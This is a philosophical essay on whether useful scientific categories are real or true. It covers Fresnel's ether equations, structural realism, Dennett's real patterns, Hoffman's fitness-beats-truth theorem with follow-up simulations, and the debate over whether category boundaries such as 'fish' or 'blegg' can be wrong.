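Physicists no longer believe in the ether, but they still use this equation. Neuenschwander (2026), in *The Laws of Reflection, Refraction, and Relative Amplitudes*, derives the relative sizes of the three waves from Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields. In this derivation, f, g and h are strengths of the electric field. The electric field along the surface is the same on both sides, so f + g = h as before. The magnetic field along the surface is also the same on both sides, which for ordinary glass means that

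(f − g) cos i / c₁ = h cos r / c₂

Substituting the law of refraction turns this into Fresnel's equation.

| | Fresnel's derivation | Derivation from Maxwell's equations |
|---|---|---|
| What f, g and h measure | The size of the ether's vibration | The strength of the electric field |
| Why f + g = h | The ether does not tear | The electric field matches across the surface |
| Second condition | The ether's energy balances | The magnetic field matches across the surface |
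| g/f | −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) | −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) |

The ether's supposed mechanical properties helped less than Fresnel's reasoning suggests. In 1837 the English mathematician George Green worked out how an elastic solid would behave at such a boundary. He recovered this equation, but his result for light that vibrates in the other direction disagreed with Fresnel's correct one. Fresnel had succeeded partly because he ignored some conditions that a real solid would have to meet.

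### Structural realism and Newman's objection

Worrall used the Fresnel case in 1989 to introduce structural realism, the view that we learn from successful theories how things are related but not what the things are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he hoped to get "the best of both worlds". On this view, Fresnel's theory succeeded because light behaves as its equations require, and physicists' later rejection of the ether is unsurprising.

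Categories can survive in the same way. Fresnel sorted light by the direction of its vibration, and physicists still do, although they have changed their minds about what vibrates. Chemists who believed in phlogiston grouped burning, rusting and breathing together. Modern chemists still do, but because all three use up oxygen, not because they release phlogiston.

Fresnel's equations are an unusually favourable case, since they survived intact. More often an old equation survives only as an approximation, as Newton's laws did in relativity. The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) argues that Worrall and other realists have won only "Pyrrhic victories", because they use the present theory to identify the trustworthy parts of an old one. Nineteenth-century physicists would have picked different parts. Laudan recalls Maxwell's remark that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical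 entity. If Maxwell could not tell which part of the theory would last, physicists today may not be able to either.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic objection to an earlier version of the view. Bertrand Russell, who had defended that version, conceded the point. Suppose all we know about three hidden things is that some relation puts them in order. Putnam's cat, dog and cherry fit this description, since we can define a relation by listing the pairs cat–dog, dog–cherry and cat–cherry. Any other three things would fit it too. So if we know only that a relation with this structure exists, we know only that there are at least three things.

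A structural realist can answer that theories also link hidden structure to observations. The philosopher Frank Ramsey's method replaces "the ether" with "something", so the theory becomes the claim that something vibrates in certain ways and makes windows reflect certain amounts of light. But if any list of pairs counts as a relation, this weaker theory is true as long as its observable predictions are correct and enough hidden things exist. Believing it is then little more than believing that the original theory predicts well.

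Structural realists can answer Newman by counting only real physical relations, much as Lewis allowed words to refer only to fairly natural classes. But they then claim to know something besides structure. Structural realism therefore cannot replace the idea that some divisions are real, because it has no substantial content without that idea.

### Useful falsehoods

The American philosopher William James came close to identifying truth with success. In *Pragmatism* (1907), he held that true beliefs are those that prove expedient in the long run and on the whole. A lost hiker who thinks a cow path leads to a house, follows it and finds the house has made the belief true in James's sense. For James, a convenient belief also had to fit later experience to be true. Ptolemy's astronomy had been expedient for centuries, but James thought it true only within the limits of what people had then observed.

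Russell objected that it is often harder to find out whether a belief has good effects than whether it is true in the ordinary sense. He suggested that it would be easier to discover whether popes are infallible than whether it is good for people to think so. James's view also conflicts with the no-miracles argument, which uses a theory's truth to explain its success, because truth can't be the reason for success if it consists in success.

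Hans Vaihinger, a German philosopher, kept truth and usefulness apart. In *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911), he distinguished hypotheses, which people hope to verify, from fictions, which they use while knowing them to be false. One of his examples was Linnaeus's classification of plants by their stamens and pistils, which put unrelated plants together but made them easy to look up. Another came from early calculus. To find the slope of x², mathematicians increased x by a tiny amount e and divided the change in x² by e:

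((x + e)² − x²) / e = 2x + e

They then dropped the e and got the right answer, 2x. They had to treat e as nonzero to divide by it and as zero to drop it. Vaihinger thought such methods work because the second error cancels the first.

More recent philosophers have studied idealisations, the deliberate falsehoods in scientific models. Catherine Elgin calls the good ones "felicitous falsehoods". The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but it gives the pressure of nitrogen in an ordinary room to within about 0.1%. Elgin argues that such a model gives real understanding because it makes certain features of a gas stand out. Angela Potochnik goes further and argues that science aims more at understanding than at truth, and that idealisations contribute directly to that understanding. Biologists, for instance, often assume that a population is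 infinitely large, which removes the effects of chance and lets them see what natural selection does by itself.

A useful model can be false in some respect without being useful because of it. To test whether the error contributes to the model's usefulness, one can correct the error and see whether the model becomes less useful.

| Useful falsehood | What happens if someone corrects it |
|---|---|
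| Light is a vibration of the ether | The predictions about reflection stay the same |
| e is both zero and not zero | The answers stay the same, and the reasoning becomes valid |
| Gas molecules have no size | The predictions improve, but the calculations become harder |
| A population is infinite | The predictions improve, but the effect of selection is harder to see |
| It is ten minutes later than it really is | The owner of a fast clock misses the train |

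In the first two cases, the falsehood did nothing useful. The falsehoods in the ideal gas law and the infinite population do help, but mainly by making the models simpler. Both models stay accurate only where the neglected factor hardly matters. At several hundred atmospheres, molecules are so crowded that their size makes a large difference, and the ideal gas law fails. A realist can explain the success of both models with a true statement, such as "the size of the molecules makes almost no difference here".

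Only the clock is useful because it misleads someone. Its success is evidence about its owner's habits rather than about the time. Most idealisations that philosophers discuss do not depend on misleading anyone, so although they show that models do not have to be wholly true, they are weak evidence that success has nothing to do with truth.

Categories can also be useful because they match how people already think. Ross (2023), in *A flexible, sloppy blob?*, discusses Basic Formal Ontology, a set of very general categories that helps different AI systems search and reason about biomedical data. Its defenders argue that categories from fundamental physics would usually be impractical here. Ross replies that the designers want machines to share concepts with human users, which is closer to studying human thought than to describing the deep structure of the world. If so, the success of these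 categories is mainly evidence about how their users think.

### Real patterns

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to connect usefulness and reality in *Real Patterns* (1991). He held that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of them, even if no one has found that description. Random data contain no patterns in this sense, because nothing shorter than the full list can reproduce them.

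Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, and the same rules apply to all cells at each step:

- A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off.
- A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

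A glider is a particular arrangement of five cells that are on. After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. The cells themselves only turn on and off, but anyone who watches the grid sees something crawl across it.

Suppose a grid of a million cells contains a single glider. Recording the state of every cell at each of 1,000 steps takes a billion bits. Someone who knows about gliders needs about 20 bits for the starting position and 4 more for the direction and the stage of the cycle, plus a short general rule about how gliders move. To find where the glider will be after 1,000 steps, they divide by four and count 250 cells along the diagonal. Applying Conway's rules to every cell would take a billion small calculations.

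This shortcut can fail if another object is in the way, because the glider may break up. Dennett thought it could still be sensible to accept occasional errors, since the shortcut saves so much calculation. He also allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same data, with different errors, and that neither would have to be wrong. He wanted to treat beliefs the same way. We predict what people will do by attributing beliefs to them, and for Dennett the success of these predictions makes the beliefs real.

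The choice of language affects the length of a description, but the difference hardly matters for a record this long. But a short description of past data may not hold in the future, so Dennett's test does not solve Goodman's problem. The test also counts a great many patterns as real.

James Ladyman and Don Ross added two conditions in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). A real pattern must support predictions beyond the data in which someone finds it, from at least one physically possible point of view. It must also be needed to keep track of something. An "object" made up of one glider and a motionless block on the far side of the grid fails the second condition, because anyone who tracks the two separately loses no information.

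Ladyman and Ross applied the idea to everything that exists, including stones, tables and particle accelerators, partly because of physics. Ross explains that physicists now treat particles as excitations of fields, and that entangled particles lack the individuality philosophers expected objects to have. Ladyman and Ross give physics priority when it conflicts with another science, but they deny that the other sciences reduce to it. On this account, gliders are as real as cells, and biological species can be as real as physical fields.

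Ladyman and Ross's view explains why many useful categories are also real. If a category allows people to predict a large amount of data from a short description, the data must contain some regularity, and Ladyman and Ross require little more than that for a category to be real. A pluralist who accepts this view can keep most of the conclusion of the no-miracles argument, but the view does not show that the scientist's account of the pattern is correct. Fresnel, for example, found a real pattern in reflected light but was wrong about its cause.

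### Whether truth comes in degrees

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2024 that people should judge whole models as more or less true, instead of sorting individual statements into true and false. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it can't be completely true, but it would be absurd to call it simply false. Newton's mechanics is further from the truth, and Aristotle's is further still. Like Putnam, Ngo thinks we need to say how well theories describe reality in order to explain why they predict so many different things.

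Ngo gives an example of what can go wrong with separate statements. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and every point on a sphere's surface is exactly the same distance from its centre. It follows that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which sounds ridiculous because the Earth has mountains. Ngo would say that the distances are equal in the spherical model, and then ask how closely the model matches the Earth.

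Ngo admits that nobody has a satisfactory definition of degrees of truth. The philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without having fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another by this definition. If a theory implies a falsehood F, adding a new truth T makes it also imply "T and F", which is a new falsehood. Removing a falsehood also removes some true consequences.

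John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that Ngo had mixed up several problems, none of which requires degrees of truth. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how many metres they might be off by. Words like "large" mean different things in different contexts. Many categories have fuzzy boundaries, but Wentworth would treat them as statistical clusters, so that a borderline case has some probability of belonging to each cluster. He added that some of this uncertainty could remain even for someone who knew every physical fact. In a standard model of a gas, for example, the speeds of all the molecules determine the temperature very precisely but not exactly.

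Ngo later answered that vagueness is not a kind of uncertainty. Someone who gives "the Earth is a sphere" a probability of 80% or more because "sphere" is vague must give at least that probability to everything that follows from it. That includes the claim that all points on the surface are equally far from the centre, which is certainly false.

This is a good objection to using probabilities for approximations, but Wentworth's treatment of the shop avoids it. The Earth's radius is about 6,357 kilometres at the poles and 6,378 at the equator. The Earth is therefore a sphere to within about 0.3%, and all points on its surface are equally far from the centre to within the same margin. Both statements include their margin of error, so neither has to be treated as only partly true.

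A margin of error is a less useful measure of how close a theory is to the truth when the theory is about things that do not exist. Fresnel's equation for light reflected from glass is the same as the one physicists now derive from Maxwell's equations, so it is equally accurate. Anyone who thinks the modern theory is closer to the truth must therefore mean something other than that it predicts reflection more accurately.

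## When tracking payoffs beats tracking the world

Quine thought that natural selection explains why people's inborn sense of similarity suits the world. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution should instead have given animals categories that track payoffs, because animals leave more offspring if they find food and mates, whether or not they see these things as they really are. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare perception to a computer desktop. Two files may sit in the same folder on the screen but lie far apart on the disk, and the folder is easy to use because the desktop hides such details. According to the theory, even space, time and physical objects are part of the desktop, not the world behind it. If so, a category could stay useful for as long as a species exists without matching any division in the world.

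### Water for one need and for two

Suppose pools contain between 0 and 100 units of water, with every amount equally likely. An animal scores 100 points at a pool with 50 units and loses one point for each unit above or below that, because too little water leaves it thirsty and too much may drown it. The animal cannot see the exact amount and has only two signals.

If the signals mean "less than 50" and "more than 50", pools of either kind are worth 75 points on average, so the signals don't help an animal choose between them. If they mean "25 to 75" and "the rest", the averages are 87.5 and 62.5. Both schemes carry exactly one bit of information about the amount of water, but only the second carries information about the payoff. The second scheme groups almost dry pools with overflowing ones, and an animal using it cannot tell which of two pools holds more.

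Now suppose the animal wants 80 units when it is thirsty and 20 when it is sated, and is thirsty half the time. When it is thirsty, pools with more than 50 units are worth 87 points on average and pools with less are worth 45. When it is sated, these values swap. The animal can use the same two signals for both needs, by going to "more" when thirsty and "less" when sated. The other scheme now helps little, since "25 to 75" is worth 70 points on average and "the rest" 62, whether the animal is thirsty or sated.

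| Signals | Average points from choosing between two pools, if the best amount is always 50 | The same, if the best amount is 80 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "Less than 50" and "more than 50" | 75 | 76.5 |
| "25 to 75" and "the rest" | 81.25 | 68 |

An animal with more signals could combine the schemes for its different needs. Suppose a pool is good if it is within 25 units of the best amount for the animal's current need. The animal then needs to separate pools above 55 from the rest when it is thirsty, and pools below 45 from the rest when it is sated. Combining these divisions gives three categories in order from low to high: 0 to 45, 45 to 55 and 55 to 100. If only pools within 10 units of the best amount were good, the combination would recover less of the order, because the pools that are good for neither need would include very low, middling and very high amounts.

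Exact payoffs give even more information. To an animal that always wants 50 units, pools of 30 and 70 are both worth 80 points. To the animal with two needs, the pool of 30 is worth 50 points when it is thirsty and 90 when it is sated, while the pool of 70 is worth 90 when it is thirsty and 50 when it is sated. No two amounts have the same pair of payoffs, so anyone who knew both payoffs could work out the amount.

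The shortage of signals also matters. With three signals, even an animal that always wants 50 could divide the range at 25 and 75, which would preserve the order and earn as much as separating "25 to 75" from "the rest".

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, proved a theorem that they take to support interface theory. The theorem compares two ways of using the same signals. An animal chooses among territories that it can perceive only through signals. It knows how common each state of the world is, how likely each state is to produce each signal, and what each state is worth to it.

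- An animal with the Truth strategy works out the single most probable state behind each signal. It then chooses the signal whose most probable state is worth the most.
- An animal with the Fitness-only strategy considers every state that could have produced a signal, and averages their payoffs according to their probabilities. It then chooses the signal with the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two signals. The richest food is rare.

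| Food | Payoff | Share of all food | Probability after signal 1 | Probability after signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/7 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| B | 4 | 3/7 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| C | 3 | 3/7 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

The most probable food is B after signal 1 and C after signal 2. Since B is worth more than C, the Truth animal chooses signal 1, which has an average payoff of (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5. The Fitness-only animal chooses signal 2, which has a higher average payoff of (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3) / 15 = 6.6 because the rich food is more likely after signal 2.

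In general, the average payoff of a signal x is

F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x)

where f(w) is the payoff of state w and P(w | x) is its probability given the signal. The Fitness-only animal picks the signal with the largest F(x), so no other way of choosing among the same signals can do better on average. If the two strategies favour different signals, Fitness-only animals earn more against opponents of either kind, and in a large population they drive the Truth animals to extinction. Prakash and colleagues calculate that with n signals, this happens for at least a fraction (n − 3)/(n − 1) of all possible payoffs and probabilities. The fraction is zero for three signals, 78% for ten and 98% for a hundred.

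That calculation allows payoffs to vary in any way, even jumping up and down between neighbouring states. In nature, similar amounts of water usually have similar payoffs. The payoff of the most probable state is then a better guide to the average payoff, and the two strategies should agree more often than the formula suggests.

The comparison of averages does not need this assumption, but it is a familiar point about decisions. Someone who thinks a mushroom is 60% likely to be edible should not eat it, although "edible" is their best guess. People who refuse it care about the truth as much as anyone, and they use more of what they know than people who act as if their best guess were certain. Both kinds of animal in the theorem have the same signals, so the theorem gives little reason to think that evolved categories fail to match the world. Games in which the signals differ, as in the water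 example, are better evidence for that.

### Animals with several needs

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Martínez rebuilt one of these games and then changed it. In the original game, a quantity runs from 0 to 1, and its payoff is a bell curve with a peak at 0.5. The animal has four signals, ranked from lowest to highest, and always takes whichever of three items gives the highest signal. It earns 0.48 on average with the best signals that preserve the quantity's order, and 0.67 with the best signals free of that restriction. Much of this gap arises because the animal must prefer higher signals, so when the signals preserve order, it chooses an item at 1, which is worth almost nothing, over one at 0.3. If it could prefer a middle signal, it could keep the order, divide the range at 0.35 and 0.65, and earn about 0.62.

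Martínez's new version is based on bark beetles, some of which choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In the model, the best strength of smell is 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones, like the two amounts of water. The beetle knows the colour, and chooses the tree with the lowest signal among dark trees and the highest among light ones. It earns 0.66 with signals that preserve order, but only 0.44 with the best payoff-based signals. Signals that preserve order do better whenever the two best strengths are more than about 0.15 apart. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the beetles with payoff-based signals ignore the bark when they choose.

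In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues let every animal adapt its choices to its current need. Their world has 11 amounts of a resource, and each animal sees every amount as red or green. One animal might see amounts 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green, while another sees 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red. Berke and colleagues count a scheme as true if it preserves order, meaning that all the reds are on one side of all the greens. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible schemes preserve order.

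Each simulation began with 1,000 animals that had random schemes. In every generation, each animal made 100 choices among 2 to 11 amounts. For each choice, it knew which need it was serving and picked the colour with the higher average payoff for that need. Animals had offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 colours in an offspring's scheme had a 0.1% chance of switching. Berke and colleagues excluded needs for which more is always better, or always worse, because these would have favoured true schemes automatically. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of needs, and a shorter set with two needs that overlapped to different degrees.

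| Needs | Simulations in which the commonest scheme was true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |
| 2, almost identical | 10% |
| 2, overlapping by about half | 91% |
| 2, overlapping by about a tenth | 100% |

The variety of needs therefore matters more than their number. The winning schemes were true but crude. With 2,000 needs, 82% of the surviving animals split the 11 amounts as evenly as possible into a low group and a high group.

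These results assume that an animal's current needs don't change how it sees things. If a pool looked different to a thirsty animal and a sated one, each need could have its own payoff-based scheme. Berke and colleagues point out that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who have just measured them. Some psychologists reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect disappeared when experimenters gave participants another reason for wearing the backpack. Whether needs affect perception remains controversial, and Berke and colleagues present their conclusion as conditional on the assumption that they don't.

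Hoffman had considered the possibility of many needs. In 2012, Hoffman and Singh saw no principled reason why more needs should produce truer perceptions, but left the question open until someone built detailed models. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, has since proved a general result. For two states w₁ and w₂, let

σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average over all needs of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

where needs count for more if they are more frequent or more important. A fixed set of categories loses no information about payoffs exactly when σ² is zero for every pair of states that share a category. For pools of 30 and 70 units, σ² is zero if the animal always wants 50, and 1,600 if it wants 80 and 20 equally often. Adding a need can increase the number of categories an animal requires for this but never reduce it. If it has too few signals, the best scheme merges the states whose confusion costs least.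 A theorem about artificial agents similarly links success at many goals to having a model of the world.

Other critics reach related conclusions. *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* (Angelucci et al.) finds that partly accurate perception wins when the model's environment can change. *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (Worden, 2024) argues that fitness beats truth only for animals with very few possible actions. A bee, for example, can land on any irregular surface, so it has to know where the surface is.

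Dalla Riva's result also limits how much truth we should expect evolution to produce. An animal can keep two states in the same category forever if the differences between them never affect it. An animal with many needs should have categories that follow only the real divisions that matter to it, and a species with different needs should have different categories, as pluralist realists would expect.

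### When a coarser grouping pays

Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, worked out every case in a world with only four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. An agent can partition these states in 15 ways, just as it can the shark, the tuna, the dolphin and the cow. The three tasks are to name the left digit, to name the right digit, and to say whether the digits differ. The score is the share of answers an agent can get right by making the best use of its categories.

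If the task is to name the left digit, an agent that groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 retains one bit about the world and always answers correctly. An agent that groups 00 with 10 and recognises 01 and 11 individually retains 1.5 bits on average, but is right only 75% of the time because it can't distinguish 00 from 10, which have different left digits.

Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared all 105 pairs of groupings on each task and each combination of tasks, making 735 comparisons. They also compared 181 versions of the groupings that differ in what the agent's senses can detect and how many categories it has room for.

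| Result | Each grouping counted once | All 181 versions |
|---|---|---|
| The grouping with less information scores higher | 60 | 7,344 |
| The grouping with more information scores higher | 296 | 51,891 |
| Different information, same score | 211 | 23,673 |
| Same information | 168 | 31,122 |
| Total | 735 | 114,030 |

The grouping with less information scores higher in 8% of the comparisons by one count and 6% by the other. These percentages describe this small world and don't measure how common such cases are among animals. In 135 comparisons on single tasks, one grouping kept all the distinctions of the other and added new ones. This finer grouping scored higher 90 times, equally 45 times and never lower. That it never scored lower is a more general finding, because an agent can always give the same answer for both halves of a divided category. Before costs, a grouping with less information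 can therefore score higher only by making a useful distinction that the other lacks.

This changes if an agent loses points for each bit it retains. With a single category, it retains nothing and gets half its answers right. If it separates 11 from the other three states, it retains 0.81 bits and gets 75% right. Separating 11 is therefore better only if the penalty is less than about 31 percentage points per bit. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also tried penalizing sensory distinctions, the number of categories in use and the number available. Each penalty reversed the order in a different set of cases, ranging from 30,414 to 51,891 of the 114,030 comparisons.

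Memory and processing use a brain's resources, and coarse categories can save a lot of them. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2015) reports simulations in which an organism could reduce hundreds of states to a few dozen while losing only about 1% of its fitness. For example, an organism should run from both lions and tigers, so it might group them in one category, which is coarse but not false. It must still distinguish tigers from bushes.

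### Whether payoff categories are false

In most of these models, a scheme is true if it preserves some structure of the world, such as the order of amounts. A scheme that divides pools into "25 to 75" and "the rest" fails this test. But an animal that receives the signal "25 to 75" from a pool of 40 units is not mistaken about that pool. The signal leaves out whether the pool holds more or less than another. "The rest" is a stranger category because it groups nearly dry pools with overflowing ones, which have little in common except being bad for the animal. The water example therefore shows that evolution could produce categories that are unnatural in Lewis's sense without being false.

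Hoffman does not accept this milder reading. In a rejoinder to critics in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he says that perceptions are only good enough to beat competitors and do not truly represent even payoffs. One of his examples is a jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles. Martínez mentions a reply by the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, who suggests that the beetle may correctly perceive a shiny brown surface but respond to it wrongly.

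Some useful perceptions would be plainly false. In a comment on Leiter Reports (2019), a reader recalls the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that registers a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and survives because it flees sooner. But an animal that registered 30 feet correctly and fled at that distance would survive just as well. The error helps only because the animal's rule for fleeing lets predators get too close. The same comment cites work by Adrienne Prettyman on real inaccuracies in human spatial vision that make it easier to tell things apart. These inaccuracies are better evidence that error can be useful, but they are distortions within a largely workable picture of space and do not suggest that space itself is an illusion.

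### Whether the argument undermines itself

Hoffman's argument needs natural selection to be real, but biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, animals and instruments. If perception does not show us the world, it is unclear why anyone should trust this evidence. The Psychonomic Society commentary *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* calls the theory self-contradictory. Hoffman and colleagues even hold that neurons are icons in the human interface, so brain science cannot give a direct view of the causes of behaviour either.

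The Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* answers the related worry that if the theory is true, nobody could know it. It says that no amount of data can prove any scientific theory, because many others would fit the same data. This does not answer the stronger objection that interface theory takes away the ordinary evidence for one of its own premises. Other theories also lack proof, but their truth would not be a reason to distrust the observations that support them.

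A better defence is to treat the argument as conditional. The abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* assumes that perception involves inferring states of the objective world, and concludes that a strategy that doesn't estimate those states does better. An argument of this form could show that the usual view of perception has a problem by its own standards, without requiring us to accept that view. It could not show that interface theory is true, since someone who gives up the usual view also loses the reason for believing the evolutionary premises.

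The milder conclusion, that evolved categories are selective, does not have this problem. A biologist who dates a fossil, compares it with living species and looks for similar ones in other rocks uses the same perceptions for several purposes. In Berke and colleagues' simulations, the animals that evolved categories matching the order of the world were those with very different purposes.

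## Categories chosen for benefits other than prediction

The animals in these models benefit from a category only by making better choices with it. People can also benefit from the effect a label has on someone else. For example, a company might call its clerks vice presidents because the title pleases them. Since 2008, several writers on rationality have debated whether a category chosen for such a benefit can be mistaken.

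### Whales, fish and borders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, thinks a category can be wrong whatever people want from it. In *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008), he treats words as labels for clusters of similar things, and drawing a boundary as a guess about which things belong together. Suppose someone in the eighteenth century had coined a word for whatever lightning, compasses and hypnosis have in common. The mistake would have been natural, since hypnosis was then known as "animal magnetism". But nobody could have worked out how the thing behind the word operates, because the category included hypnosis, which has nothing to do with electricity, and left out light, which does. Yudkowsky says the same about a list of fish that includes dolphins. Set theory guarantees that the list exists, but whoever made it guessed wrong about what the animals share.

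His list of such mistakes, *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong*, includes words for things that share only the traits that define them, as round green things do. His example is "wiggin", a word for people with green eyes and black hair who have nothing else in common.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took the other side in a 2014 essay, *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (audio on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). The essay begins with people who think the Bible is wrong to say a fish swallowed Jonah, because the animal was a whale. Alexander answers that the ancient Hebrews could have sequenced the genome of every animal in the sea and still called a whale a fish without making a mistake. He imagines King Solomon with one ministry for water animals and another for land animals, and argues that whales should go to the water ministry because it has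 the boats.

Alexander compares categories to national borders. In passages quoted in *Borders Are Subjective*, he calls it a brute fact that the Zambezi River is full of angry hippos, but says that people can negotiate over whether the river belongs to Namibia. Whales have little hairs whatever anyone decides, but people can also negotiate over whether whales are fish. On this view, borders cannot be false, though a border that achieves nothing people want from it can be stupid.

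Another blogger, Zack Davis, replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). Davis explains in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* that his dispute with Alexander arose over how to classify transgender people.

Davis grants that sailors had a good reason to want a single word covering salmon, sharks and dolphins. Animals that live in water tend to have fins and a streamlined shape, so someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can predict both. But 97% of known fish species lay eggs, and anyone who expects the same of dolphins will be wrong. Davis pictures each animal as a point in a space of properties, much like one of Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces. The point (1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2) is close to (1, 2, 2, 1) in its first two coordinates and to (8, 9, 9, 10) in its last two. Dolphins are likewise close to fish in some respects and to other mammals in others.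 People choose which dimensions to look at according to their purposes, but the clusters they find in those dimensions depend on the world.

Like promiscuous realism, this view allows several correct boundaries. But Davis, unlike Alexander, thinks a boundary can be wrong if it matches no cluster. A political map may leave out mountains, but a map of mountains is bad if it leaves out Everest because the mapmaker's sister died there.

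One objection is that a person can call dolphins fish and still predict everything about them correctly. Davis replies with an example of two equal-sized clusters, one around (1, 2, 3) and the other around (2, 4, 6). If one word covers both, the best guess from the word alone is 3 for the second number and 4.5 for the third, which is wrong for both clusters. Someone who sees that the first number is 2 and correctly expects 4 and 6 must still be distinguishing the clusters in thought, and has changed only their vocabulary.

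"Fish" is an awkward example for anyone who wants to define animal categories by ancestry. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* reports that in 2021 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that mammals are also fish by descent. An encyclopedia quoted in *The Decline of the Fish/Mammal Distinction?* (2017) counts lungfish as fish, though they are more closely related to cows than to salmon. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, Davis argues that specialists aren't the only people with a reason to care about ancestry, because relatives inherit a huge number of traits together, including many that nobody has looked at. Unrelated animals that live in the same way come to resemble each other mainly in the traits that suit that way of life.

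This is a good reason to have the word "mammal", but it doesn't show that "fish" must exclude dolphins. John Dupré doubts that anything could show this. In *Are Whales Fish?*, in The MIT Press Reader, he says that whales really were fish when people called them fish. He thinks they no longer are because almost all educated people are now confident that they aren't.

### What a shifted boundary costs

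Yudkowsky and Davis both use the example of a factory where workers sort blue eggs, called bleggs, from red cubes, called rubes. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and that every blegg contains vanadium and every rube contains palladium. A correct label then gives the full 1 bit of information about which metal an object contains.

Now suppose the factory starts to call a tenth of the rubes "bleggs". Objects with the label "blegg" then make up 55% of the total, and 1 in 11 of them contains palladium. The uncertainty that remains after hearing the label is

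0.55 × [(10/11) log₂(11/10) + (1/11) log₂ 11] ≈ 0.24 bits

so the label now carries only about 0.76 bits.

| | Correct labels | A tenth of rubes relabelled | Half of rubes relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called "blegg", contains vanadium | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Called "blegg", contains palladium | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Called "rube", contains palladium | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| Information about the metal | 1 bit | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |

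The factory has relabelled only 5% of all objects, but the label has lost 24% of its information. A small change loses this much because nobody can be certain any more that a "blegg" contains vanadium. The calculation assumes that listeners know about the change. Those who don't will expect vanadium in every "blegg" and be wrong about 1 in 11.

Davis makes a similar calculation for job titles. Two-thirds of jobs are simple and badly paid and have modest titles, while the rest are difficult and well paid and have impressive ones. Applicants can infer the pay from the title, which carries about 0.92 bits of information about pay. Then companies give impressive titles to half of the badly paid jobs, without changing anything else. An impressive title now goes with good pay only half the time, and titles carry about 0.25 bits. The new titles may please the employees who receive them, but applicants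 can infer less about pay from a title.

Two category boundaries can convey the same number of bits but be useful for different purposes. As Davis noted in 2021, someone guessing a random number from 1 to 8 learns 1 bit from hearing whether it is even or odd, and also 1 bit from hearing whether it is above 4. If they guess the average of the remaining numbers, their average squared error is 5.25 before they hear anything, 5 after they hear whether the number is even or odd, and 1.25 after they hear whether it is above 4. Categories that group nearby numbers are much better for someone who needs to be roughly right. But someone who wants to know whether that number of coins can be divided equally between two people needs to know whether it is even or odd.

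### Whether a worse boundary is a form of deception

Davis also claimed that people who choose a less informative boundary are usually trying to mislead others or themselves. In one example, the factory pays its supplier $2 for each blegg and $1 for each rube, and the engineer who programs the sorting machine owns a share of the supplier. The engineer makes money by defining "blegg" a little more broadly.

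In another example, a seller delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. In one case, the seller is lying, but buyers in that country know that a third of bars labeled "gold" are silver. In the other, the seller uses "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers, and the buyer knows this. Davis sees no functional difference between the two cases, because the buyer gets the same information from the receipt in both, 0.31 bits about each bar, as in the last column of the table.

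The two cases do differ if the buyer can read the serial numbers. Suppose that half of the gold bars have even numbers. Under the strange definition, any "gold" bar with an even number must really be gold, and the buyer's information rises to 0.5 bits per bar. If the seller lies at random, the serial numbers don't help the buyer. A strange category that people state openly and apply consistently therefore differs from a lie, even if it is less informative than the usual one.

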